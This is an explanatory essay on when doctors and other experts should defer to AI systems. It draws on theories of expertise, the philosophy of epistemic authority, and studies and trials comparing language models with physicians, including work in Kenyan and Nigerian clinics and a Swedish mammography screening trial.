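The results are also awkward for the Dreyfus brothers because, after the interviews, the nurses' knowledge looked a lot like a set of rules, and new nurses could learn from it. But applying the rules still takes a trained eye. One cue on Militello's list is simply the "look" of the baby, and a new nurse has to see many babies before that means anything to her.

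### When institutions demand reasons

The brothers also had a safety argument, which is more about institutions than individual decisions. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems* they imagine a ballistics expert who has examined thousands of bullets and the guns that fired them. He tells a court that he has no doubt this bullet came from this gun, and gives no other reason. The opposing lawyer would ridicule him and the jury would ignore him. So he learns to talk about individual marks on the metal and the principles that link them to the barrel, although that isn't how he knows the bullet came from the gun. Over time the courts come to prefer witnesses who are good at giving reasons to those who are good at matching bullets. The brothers point out that judges themselves rarely explain why they chose one precedent over another.

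They feared the same thing was happening wherever several people share a decision. Each wants reasons the others can check, and computers are good at supplying them. If institutions reward only calculative rationality, people will stop developing anything better, and eventually nobody will be able to tell when the calculation is wrong.

Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, describes a related way for expertise to disappear. Sentencing calls for a judge who can weigh the circumstances of a crime and the offender's background. If a legislature decided that sentences must follow from a fixed list of facts, such as the type of crime and the offender's record, a merely competent program could do the job, because the part that needed an expert would be gone. A later comparison might find the program as accurate as any judge at applying the list, but it would not measure what was lost when judges stopped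 weighing the circumstances and background of each case.

Still, courts have a good reason to ask for explanations. A jury can't see into a witness's mind, and a feeling of certainty proves little, as Kahneman found when he assessed officer candidates. The brothers would rather have juries judge a witness by his "past record and good judgment". That is sensible if there is a record of how often the witness was right, but a ballistics expert may have declared thousands of matches without ever finding out which were wrong.

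### What survives now that systems learn from cases

The brothers' prediction that programs built from rules would be "at best competent" soon failed in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which combined such rules with an enormous amount of calculation, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Brey replied that chess is a special case because, unlike medicine and economics, it has fixed rules and, for practical purposes, a finite number of possible moves to search. But Meehl's formulas, which were far simpler than Deep Blue, had been matching or beating clinicians at some predictions for decades. The brothers could answer that people never become real experts at tasks where outcomes are so hard to predict. That answer would save their theory but limit it to tasks where experience teaches people to see what matters.

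Most of today's systems don't use an expert's rules. Engineers show a neural network many examples with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts its connections until its own answers come close. The brothers saw early on that their objection didn't apply to such networks. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, they said that these networks might become experts in isolated domains, such as chess.

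In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on positions from 10 million human games, with a conventional chess engine's estimate of how good each legal move was. The network scores each move available now and plays the one with the highest score, without looking ahead. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since almost every game soon reaches one that nobody has played before.

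This is close to the brothers' description of an expert, who has absorbed thousands of cases and sees the right move without calculating. The software that reads mammograms also learns from examples, as do the language models that have outperformed internists on written cases. When such a system disagrees with a doctor, both have learned from cases and neither can fully explain its answer, so the disagreement is no longer between rules and intuition.

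The ballistics example now works partly against the people it was meant to protect, because a neural network resembles the honest witness who has seen thousands of bullets and can't say how he knows. Hospitals accept the network because someone has tested it on cases with known outcomes. Few doctors have a comparable record, so a hospital that followed the brothers' advice to go by past performance might trust the network instead.

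Looking ahead still helps machines, as it helps people. Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. It scored 2418 in their tournament when it relied on its network's evaluations alone, and 2858 when it could also search possible continuations. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, the strongest engine of the time, as a similar combination of search and a neural network.

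The brothers' claim that expertise requires emotional involvement is clearly not true in general. Dreyfus quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess machines "do not give a damn" about winning, yet they now play better than any human. Emotional involvement may still be necessary for people. If so, a trainee who approves a system's answers all day will learn slowly, because she did not make the choices and has little reason to brood over them.

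The brothers also worried about how networks handle unfamiliar cases. They retell a legend about an army network that learned to find tanks hidden among trees. It did well on the original photographs but failed completely on new ones. All the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The story may not be true, but the problem is real, and good results on familiar cases don't rule it out. Chess is less exposed to this problem than medicine, because the board and rules never change, while a hospital's scanners and patients do.

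The point about unrecorded cues also still holds, because a system can use only the information that reaches it. At a fire in a plastics factory, one of Klein's commanders heard from his men that the roof felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to a beginner, so he went up to feel it himself, and then ordered everybody off. No network could have made that judgment from a floor plan and a temperature reading. The experts' advantage is greatest where nobody has yet asked them what they notice, and it can shrink once their cues are known. After researchers had identified the nurses' cues, Militello suggested that electronic charts should highlight them, and a system could learn from such charts.

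The fear that expertise will die out grows as the systems improve, because people have more reason to rely on a good system than on a poor one. In 1980 the Dreyfus brothers warned the Air Force that sophisticated aids might help a trainee perform better at her current stage but keep her from reaching the next. Studies have begun to test whether this happens.

In 1992 they called for research into which computer displays improve people's own intuition after enough practice on real cases, rather than concluding that experts should do without computers. They expected new information to do harm at first, because experts would either ignore it or abandon their intuition for newly invented rules. A hospital that took this seriously would test its doctors without the software, once before introducing it and again a year or two later.

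## The case for deferring only under stated conditions

Kahneman spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein showed how well people such as fire commanders use it. They expected to disagree on many issues, but after several years of comparing their views, they found that they agreed about most of what mattered. This included when a professional's intuition deserves trust, which depends very little on how sure the professional feels.

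### What skilled intuition needs

The psychologist Herbert Simon defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings a memory to mind, and the memory supplies the answer. This can work only in a task with high validity, where the cues are reliable. The person must also have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, clear feedback. The cues have to exist, but she doesn't have to be able to name them, just as a child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to explain how.

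A task can have high validity and still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the best bets reliably improve her chances, so she can learn to recognise them.

People can also get perfect feedback on a task and learn nothing from it. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) give the example of someone guessing the flips of a fair coin, who finds out at once whether she was right but never improves. Weather forecasters have both good cues and good feedback, because they work from similar data every day and know within 24 hours whether it rained. When the forecasters in one study gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. By contrast, people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time.

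Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and his predictions often came true. Less dramatic cases are common. Larrick and Feiler point out that emergency doctors see how a patient does in the first few hours but seldom learn the long-term result, which also depends on later treatment. Managers find out how the people they hired turned out, but not the people they rejected. The German radiologists had the same problem with the alerts they dismissed.

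Researchers sometimes measure validity with the *Rₑ* in Goldberg's equation, but a low value may mean either that the outcome is hard to predict or that the researcher left out the best cues or combined them too simply.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein use a simple puzzle to show that a wrong intuition can feel just like a right one. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half of the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT get it wrong, and up to 90% do at less selective ones.

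People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. For example, a doctor who gets the same account of an illness from the patient, his wife and the referral letter may feel that three sources agree, although the wife and the letter's writer are both repeating what the patient told them.

Klein had met many experts who did seem to know their limits. Structural engineers tend to refuse questions about materials they haven't worked with, and good doctors notice when a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness. Klein and Kahneman reconciled this with Kahneman's evidence by separating two abilities. An expert can learn to notice when something breaks a pattern she knows, but she gets no comparable training in noticing whether her own hunch came from experience or from a mental shortcut. So a doctor has a better reason to overrule a system when one of the patient's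 symptoms doesn't fit its diagnosis than when she feels certain.

### Shanteau's lists

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on which professions develop real expertise. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists.

| Good evidence of expertise | Poor performance despite experience | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

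Shanteau thought that the quality of expert judgment depended on predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback, and that it helped if the thing being judged didn't change. A soil sample stays the same while an expert examines it, but a job applicant may behave differently at the interview and at work.

Kahneman and Klein think that if researchers looked closely enough, they would find that experts in nearly every profession do some tasks well and others poorly, a pattern they call fractionated expertise. Auditors are better at checking unpaid invoices than at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

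Professionals find it hard to see the limits of their own expertise. They often get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, and they carry the resulting confidence over to long-term judgments, where feedback is late and sparse. A hospital therefore has to decide task by task when its doctors should defer to a system, rather than by asking who its best doctors are.

### When a formula does better

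Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do clearly better than people at the two extremes, where validity is very low or very high. They also list five requirements for building an algorithm that works:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate;
- an outcome that people can measure reliably;
- a body of similar past cases;
- benefits large enough to justify the cost;
- little chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete.

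Even then, they want people to keep checking how the algorithm performs and whether its environment has changed. They admit this is difficult, because operators become more passive once an algorithm is in charge.

Most of medicine lies between the extremes, where the scheme doesn't predict whether the expert or the system will judge better. Kahneman and Klein's point that people learn strong cues from quick feedback made sense when the systems were formulas that added up a few scores. It doesn't rule out a neural network finding a complicated pattern across thousands of pixels that no radiologist would notice, however many scans she read.

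### Three tasks

Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that newborns show early signs of an infection before it becomes obvious, and experienced nurses have seen enough sick babies to recognise these signs. A nurse's worry therefore deserves a response even when the monitoring software raises no alarm. But the software may also meet the conditions for deference, because hospitals can collect many similar cases and laboratory tests provide outcomes to learn from. If the nurse and the software both meet their conditions but disagree, the scheme doesn't settle which to follow.

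Few borrowers default, which makes defaulters hard to pick out, and Kahneman and Klein count predicting loan default as a low-validity task. The task meets the requirements for a formula well, since lenders have thousands of past loans and can easily record who stopped paying. But lenders don't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and this gap in the data affects both loan officers and formulas.

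The hardest requirement to meet is that conditions stay the same. Larrick and Feiler describe the Gaussian copula, a formula that the financial industry used to estimate how closely the risks of different investments were linked. It was elegant and easy to use, but it did not account for how mortgage failures could spread when house prices fell. A lender has good reason to defer to its formula on an ordinary application in an ordinary year, but much less reason once the economy looks unlike anything in the data behind the formula.

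Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-term predictions of political and economic events for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. They argue that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how. A formula can't find predictive cues where none exist, so its forecasts would deserve no more confidence than an expert's.

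This last case also shows a weakness in the scheme. When Tetlock began, nobody knew that the experts would fail, and Kahneman and Klein inferred that the environment was unpredictable largely from their failure. If people can only tell that a task has low validity after years of bad forecasts, the scheme is less useful for new tasks, including many that AI systems now perform.

### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

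When a system has met every requirement and has a better record than the doctor using it, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Philosophers were arguing about this long before AI, in debates about when to believe a human authority.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority's decision should pre-empt, or replace, a person's own reasons. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from what people do to what they believe. As Zagzebski explains in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), someone should let another person's belief replace her own reasons if she judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by adopting it than by working the question out herself. Zagzebski thinks even a GPS system can have this kind of authority, although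 she considers the authority of a trusted person stronger.

*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) quotes Raz's main argument, which is about track records. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a doctor answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions, and the system will be right on 27 of those. Now suppose the doctor gives the system's answer extra weight but still sides with herself on 10 of the 34, and she chooses those 10 no better than chance. On average, she will correct two of the system's errors and add eight of her own. She ends up with 16 errors, instead of the 10 she would have made by always following the system.

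People find this hard to accept. In experiments that Zagzebski cites, a light flashed green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the task was to predict the next flash. Rats always chose green and were right 75% of the time. People chose green on about three-quarters of the trials, as if they could tell when red was coming, which would make them right only about 63% of the time.

But Raz's argument depends on the person having "no other relevant information", and a doctor often has some. If she could identify five of the seven questions on which she is right and the system is wrong, but also wrongly overruled it on two others, she would cut the errors from 10 to 7. So the argument supports complete deference only for someone who can't tell which disagreements she is right about.

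*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) offers a way to defer without discarding information the system lacks. On Elga's account, a person defers completely to an adviser by believing what the adviser would believe if she also had that person's extra evidence. With software, people can sometimes find out what that would be by giving the AI the missing fact and asking it again, as Lange suggests. This doesn't work if the software can't take in the fact, as with the spongy factory roof that Klein's fire commander climbed up to feel. The expert then has to guess how the system would have responded, which again requires her own judgment.

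Lackey objects to pre-emption because it leaves people defenceless against a bad authority. She imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals and is told by him that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her own evidence, she has no grounds for rejecting it. Similarly, a dosing program might recommend ten times the usual amount of a drug. A doctor who had set aside what she knew about the drug would have no reason to hesitate.

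Zagzebski allows that a person may conclude, after careful reflection, that an authority isn't more reliable than she is on a particular question. That would justify the doctor in not deferring to the system, but only because she has consulted her own knowledge after all.

Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh with everything else. She concedes that weighing can make things worse. Someone who is bad at recognising sexism would do better to take a perceptive colleague's word, because her own prejudices might also distort how she weighs the evidence. In an earlier paper, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, she concludes that people should not always replace their own reasons with an authority's, or always add the two together. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a version of the authority view that is meant to avoid her criticisms.

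Another objection, made in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), is that pre-emption gives its worst results when the person deferring already shares the authority's belief. A doctor might diagnose pneumonia from a cough, a fever and crackling sounds in the chest, and then find that the system agrees. Under pre-emption, she would drop those three reasons and believe the diagnosis only because the system gave it. If she later learned that the system had a fault, she would have no reason left to believe it.

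The philosopher Arnon Keren pointed out to Zagzebski that someone who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgment, which avoids the worst outcome, a false belief. She replied that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that people will still do best by following it when it does. Suspending judgment can be very useful in medicine, where it often means ordering another test.

Zagzebski's reply works for software only if the software reports its uncertainty. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of a program that classifies bone marrow cells. It might give a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being an immature B-cell. Many systems would report only "plasma cell", and doctors use the plasma cell count to help decide whether a patient has multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Gitau wants such systems to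 pass doubtful cells to a specialist. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, and Gitau also wants their stated confidence to match their accuracy, so that they are right in about 70% of the cases to which they give 70%.

### Deferring to a system that nobody can explain

Both sides of this dispute were thinking mainly of human authorities, who can usually give some account of their reasons, which many AI systems can't do. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that such systems can have genuine expertise, and that high accuracy alone obliges people to rely on them. Replying to a similar argument in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) say that the comparison with experts was never meant to show that AI is one. They think that AI can be a source of authority anyway, and that it may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. For a doctor deciding whether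 to defer, a system's track record probably matters more than whether it is called an expert. People believe a thermometer's reading over their own sense of whether a child feels hot, without thinking that the thermometer is an expert.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a record of reliability can justify believing an opaque system, and they doubt that explanations can. If a second program produces a heat map showing which parts of a mole led the first program to diagnose skin cancer, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the heat map is accurate, and the second program may be just as opaque as the first.

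They would have her look instead at evidence from outside the algorithm:

- whether developers have checked its results against known solutions and real data;
- whether the results hold up when the model's assumptions change;
- how well it has worked where people have already used it;
- what experts in the field make of it.

They aren't entirely consistent, since they first say their approach doesn't require transparency and later call transparency necessary but not sufficient. But their comparison with other equipment is persuasive. Doctors rely on MRI scanners that few of them could explain, and hospitals still hold them responsible for how they use the scans.

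A system's good record at one hospital may be weak evidence of how reliable it will be at another. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

Average accuracy can also hide the failures that matter most. Plasma cells may make up only 1% to 15% of the cells in a bone marrow sample. If they make up 5%, a program that never identified one would be 95% accurate. Gitau warns that a program could do well on typical plasma cells but fail on the abnormal forms most common in aggressive disease, and that its overall score might not show this.

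The right answers may be open to dispute too. Experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells, and a majority vote among them gives a disputed cell a definite label. A program that scores 94% against those labels agrees with the panel's majority 94% of the time. The specialists' disagreement makes it harder to meet Kahneman and Klein's requirement for a reliable measure of the outcome, and to say who is right when a specialist overrules the program.

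Lange accepts that some opaque systems can warrant deference, but thinks few now do. He asks for sustained accuracy in a defined area, continuing checks, and some means for users to notice when the system has become unreliable. Narrow medical imaging programs come closest. His rule is stricter than it first appears, because "defer by default" applies only to systems that have passed these tests.

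Even a doctor who is right to believe a system may not be right to do what it recommends. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately as a precaution. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can fully accept the prediction and still disagree about which risk to take.

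### The medical bodies' rule, and the single case

The main American medical organisations have settled on a simpler rule, that AI should assist doctors and not replace them. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress this. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, similarly says in a 2024 policy paper that AI should complement clinicians' reasoning and decisions. Gitau cites World Health Organization guidance that the final decision should stay with humans.

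These positions establish who decides, which matters for responsibility and for patients who want a say in their treatment, but not when a doctor should follow the system. AI would have a supporting role whether a doctor approved every recommendation or rejected every one. If the doctor's final decision is to improve on the system's, she needs something more like Lange's conditions, and she has to be able to apply them while the patient is waiting.

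Some conditions are easy to apply. If the manufacturer tested a program only on adults, a doctor knows at once that it is unproven for a six-year-old. She is much less likely to notice that the hospital's new scanner produces slightly different images from those the program was trained on. She can't discover recurring errors from a single patient, because that requires comparing many cases.

Lange would also have the doctor stop deferring when a comparably reliable source disagrees with the system. She can see the disagreement, but she needs the other source's record on this kind of case to know whether it is comparably reliable. That source may be the doctor herself. If her record is as good as the system's, any disagreement between them is enough to suspend deference, but if she has no record, she can rely only on her confidence. The system's stated confidence isn't much better as a check.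 A figure of 70% describes how often the system is right across many similar cases, so a single result can't show the figure was wrong.

A hospital can do much of this checking in advance. It can test both the software and its doctors on its own patients, report the results separately for each kind of case, and list the groups of patients for whom nobody should rely on the software. The doctor still has to check Lange's remaining condition, which is that she knows something the system plausibly didn't take into account. She may know, for example, that the patient has just come back from a region with malaria. But unless the software shows which facts it used, she can't be sure that it left this one out. She also has to decide how much the trip should change the diagnosis.

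## Who judges more accurately, and in which cases

Any rule about when to defer to a system over an expert depends on how often each is right about the same cases. Language models now usually outperform physicians in studies that use written cases. Fewer trials have involved real patients, and their results are much less clear.

### Tests on written cases and hospital records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, o1-preview and its successor o1, with hundreds of physicians in six experiments. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

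The experiment closest to ordinary practice used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two senior physicians and the model o1 read the text of each record as it stood at three points in the visit and listed possible diagnoses each time. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told whether a person or a model had written them, and could rarely tell. The table shows the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

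| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, it was only two patients ahead of the better physician, which could easily be chance. The model's lead was largest when the record contained the least information, which is also when decisions are most urgent. But two physicians are a very small sample, and at admission they differed from each other by more than the better one differed from o1.

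Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes one patient with a blood clot in the lungs who got worse after first improving. The medical team suspected the medication wasn't working. The model pointed to a history of lupus in the record, which can cause heart inflammation, and this turned out to be the explanation.

The other experiments used written cases. In 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. Some of these puzzles could have been in the model's training data, but its list included the correct diagnosis only slightly less often for puzzles published after that data ended (73.5%) than for earlier ones (79.8%), and the difference may be due to chance.

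Two experiments included physicians who had help from AI. It would be easy to assume that they were using o1-preview, but they had GPT-4, an older model. They had also worked through the cases in earlier studies, whose scores Brodeur and colleagues reused. These are the median scores:

| | Treatment decisions (5 cases) | Diagnosis (6 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
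| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| Physicians with their usual resources | 34% | 74% |

GPT-4 did no better alone than physicians using it, so the large gap in treatment decisions between o1-preview and those physicians mostly reflects the difference between an older model and a newer one. The study did not test physicians using o1-preview. On diagnosis, with only six cases, none of o1-preview's leads was statistically significant.

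In the first version of their paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) claimed that the model showed "superhuman" ability in every experiment. They dropped that word from the *Science* version and added a warning that the newer models did not always improve on older ones.

### Newer systems

ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes tests of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, that *Science* published in October 2026. The system and the doctors began with a few facts about a patient and asked for more details or ordered medical tests. One AI program supplied the answers from the original record, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one. On 304 difficult published cases, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and general physicians 36.1%. On 325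 emergency department records, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

The doctors' score depends a good deal on the test conditions. The 36.1% is for doctors who could look things up. An earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), gave the physicians' average as 20%. The doctors were also generalists working on cases a leading journal had chosen for their difficulty, and in a hospital many of them would have called a specialist. The emergency records are closer to ordinary work, and the system's lead on them was about 34 percentage points, down from 47.

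*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested a commercial system called Doctorina on 150 primary care cases. Physicians' first diagnosis matched the reference answer in 57.0% of cases and Doctorina's in 82.0%. Four general-purpose models scored between 66.7% (Gemini) and 78.7% (Kimi).

The ranking changes when the alternative diagnoses listed with the reference answer also count as correct. Physicians then scored 85.0%, ahead of GPT at 82.0% and Gemini at 78.7%, but still behind Kimi, Claude Opus and Doctorina. Reviewers scored the general-purpose models separately from the physicians, so small differences between those models and the physicians mean little. But when the physicians missed the reference answer, they seem to have often chosen a reasonable alternative. How much such a miss matters depends on whether the alternative would have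 led to the same next test or treatment.

AI's lead was also smaller in a study with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the AI system AMIE questioned patients with urgent complaints by text chat before they saw a primary care physician. Overall, its diagnoses and treatment plans were about as good as the physicians', even though it worked only from the chat and couldn't see the patients' medical records.

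### Two trials in African clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tried to find out whether patients get better when clinicians have AI support, which tests of diagnosis can't show. They ran a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. They randomly chose 52 of 103 officers to have GPT-4o check their notes during each consultation. The other 51 used the same record system without GPT-4o.

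The software shows a green, yellow or red signal, which the officer is free to ignore. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an officer, Vyonne Njeri, who saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

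A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the notes. The odds that the diagnosis was appropriate were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group, and the odds for the treatment plan were about the same. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% in the other group (94 of 4,654).

Those raw rates can mislead because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 585 patients to the comparison group and 90 to the AI group, while another supplied 24 and 329. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial can't show that the AI helped. Michigan Public's reported "23% decrease" in treatment failures is this adjusted estimate, whereas the raw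 failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

The main problem was that treatment rarely failed. One author told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The clinics also already had regular audits and peer review, which left less for the software to improve.

The expert panel examined 1,000 cases in which the software had shown a red alert, and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

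*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted care plans with the judgment of a physician who had examined the same patient. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. After each consultation, the health worker drafted a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the patient independently, decided on the actual treatment, and rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The plans never reached the patients, so this study can't measure outcomes either.

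The health workers said the feedback helped them give better care to 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. The physicians saw little benefit, finding errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. Slightly fewer of the revised plans left out a necessary drug, but the number of useless tests rose slightly.

Laboratory results let the researchers check the model's feedback without relying on anyone's opinion. The feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, only one of which was positive. Testing 27 patients chosen at random from those the researchers screened for anaemia would have found about three positives. The feedback also led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that were negative and one that was positive. In the positive case, the model had advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker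 deleted the test and kept the drug.

Academic physicians who only read the notes judged the feedback much more helpful than the on-site physicians did. They reviewed 59 patients, whom the researchers had chosen mainly because the on-site physician had seen a serious problem in the first plan or a big change in the second. The academics judged that the feedback reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians put the reduction for the same patients at 4 points, which could be chance. The two groups disagreed mostly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term danger, or the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work.

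### Does a better process mean better care?

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026), a response to the JAMA article in favour of autonomous AI, Ranji says he thinks AI research is repeating an old mistake. He points out that hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether doctors follow a guideline, in the hope of improving outcomes. Some of these processes helped patients, but hospitals adopted others on weak evidence. The measures also tended to miss things that patients care about, such as trust and communication. Most of the evidence that AI outperforms physicians also concerns processes, including gathering information, choosing tests and making diagnoses. His main example is the Kenyan trial, in which better notes did not lead to a better outcome.

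The Nigerian study supports him more strongly. If physicians who have examined a patient see little improvement in a plan that looks much better on paper, reviewing the paperwork can't establish whether care improved. His reading of the Kenyan trial goes a little too far, because failing to detect a benefit is different from showing there was none. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, from a baseline of only about 20 per 1,000. If that estimate is right, the AI prevented about a quarter of the failures.

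People who favour autonomous AI can reply that liability and licensing rules make it hard to run the trials Ranji wants. A program can't normally hold a medical licence, and a clinic that let AI treat patients unsupervised would risk a lawsuit over every bad result. So researchers mostly test AI as an adviser, and if clinicians ignore good advice, as the Kenyan officers often did, the results will understate what the AI could do alone.

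This is a fair explanation of why the evidence is missing, but it doesn't tell anyone what the evidence would show. Researchers can also learn something without giving a program a licence. Abaluck and colleagues counted how many of the model's recommendations would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and how many would have taken it further away. These are their figures per 100 patients:

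| Type of recommendation | All recommendations: closer / further | Those the health workers followed: closer / further |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 49 / 43 | 25 / 15 |
| Laboratory tests | 37 / 49 | 18 / 22 |
| All types, including advice to the patient | 198 / 132 | 74 / 44 |

For drugs, the health workers did better by choosing which recommendations to follow, with a net gain of 10 changes per 100 patients instead of the 6 they would have had by following every one. For tests, following every recommendation would have made their plans worse. Across all types, however, following every recommendation would have brought a net gain of 66 changes instead of 30, largely because the model gave good suggestions about what else to ask, examine or record. This count gives every change equal weight and is valid only if the physician was right. By this count, the model's advice on drugs and tests also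 seems too weak for the health workers to be blamed for the poor result.

### Outcomes in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in mammography, which involved 105,934 women, found both better detection and good outcomes. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The hospitals therefore deferred to the software on how many radiologists should read each mammogram, but at least one still read every mammogram.

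Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group had 29% more detected cancers and 44% less reading work. These figures did not show whether the radiologists had missed more of the dangerous cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) answered that question in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by counting interval cancers, which are missed at screening and found before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The German study was published too early to include such a count.

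HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without. This is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, but the difference is between roughly 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could produce a gap of 11. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and it did. Screening with AI also found a larger share of all cancers than double reading, which found 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, epocrates reports, so AI found this larger share without more false alarms.

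This is better evidence for deference than any of the language model studies provide, because it covers what the system missed as well as what it found. But it applies to one narrow task, and the researchers have not yet shown that fewer women die.

### Where averages mislead

A doctor can't tell from a system's average accuracy whether it is right about a particular patient. In the primary care test, Doctorina and Kimi had similar scores, 82.0% and 78.7%, but in 29 of the 150 cases one was right and the other wrong. If a hospital switched from one to the other, its average accuracy would barely change, but its doctors would have to learn which kinds of cases the new system gets wrong.

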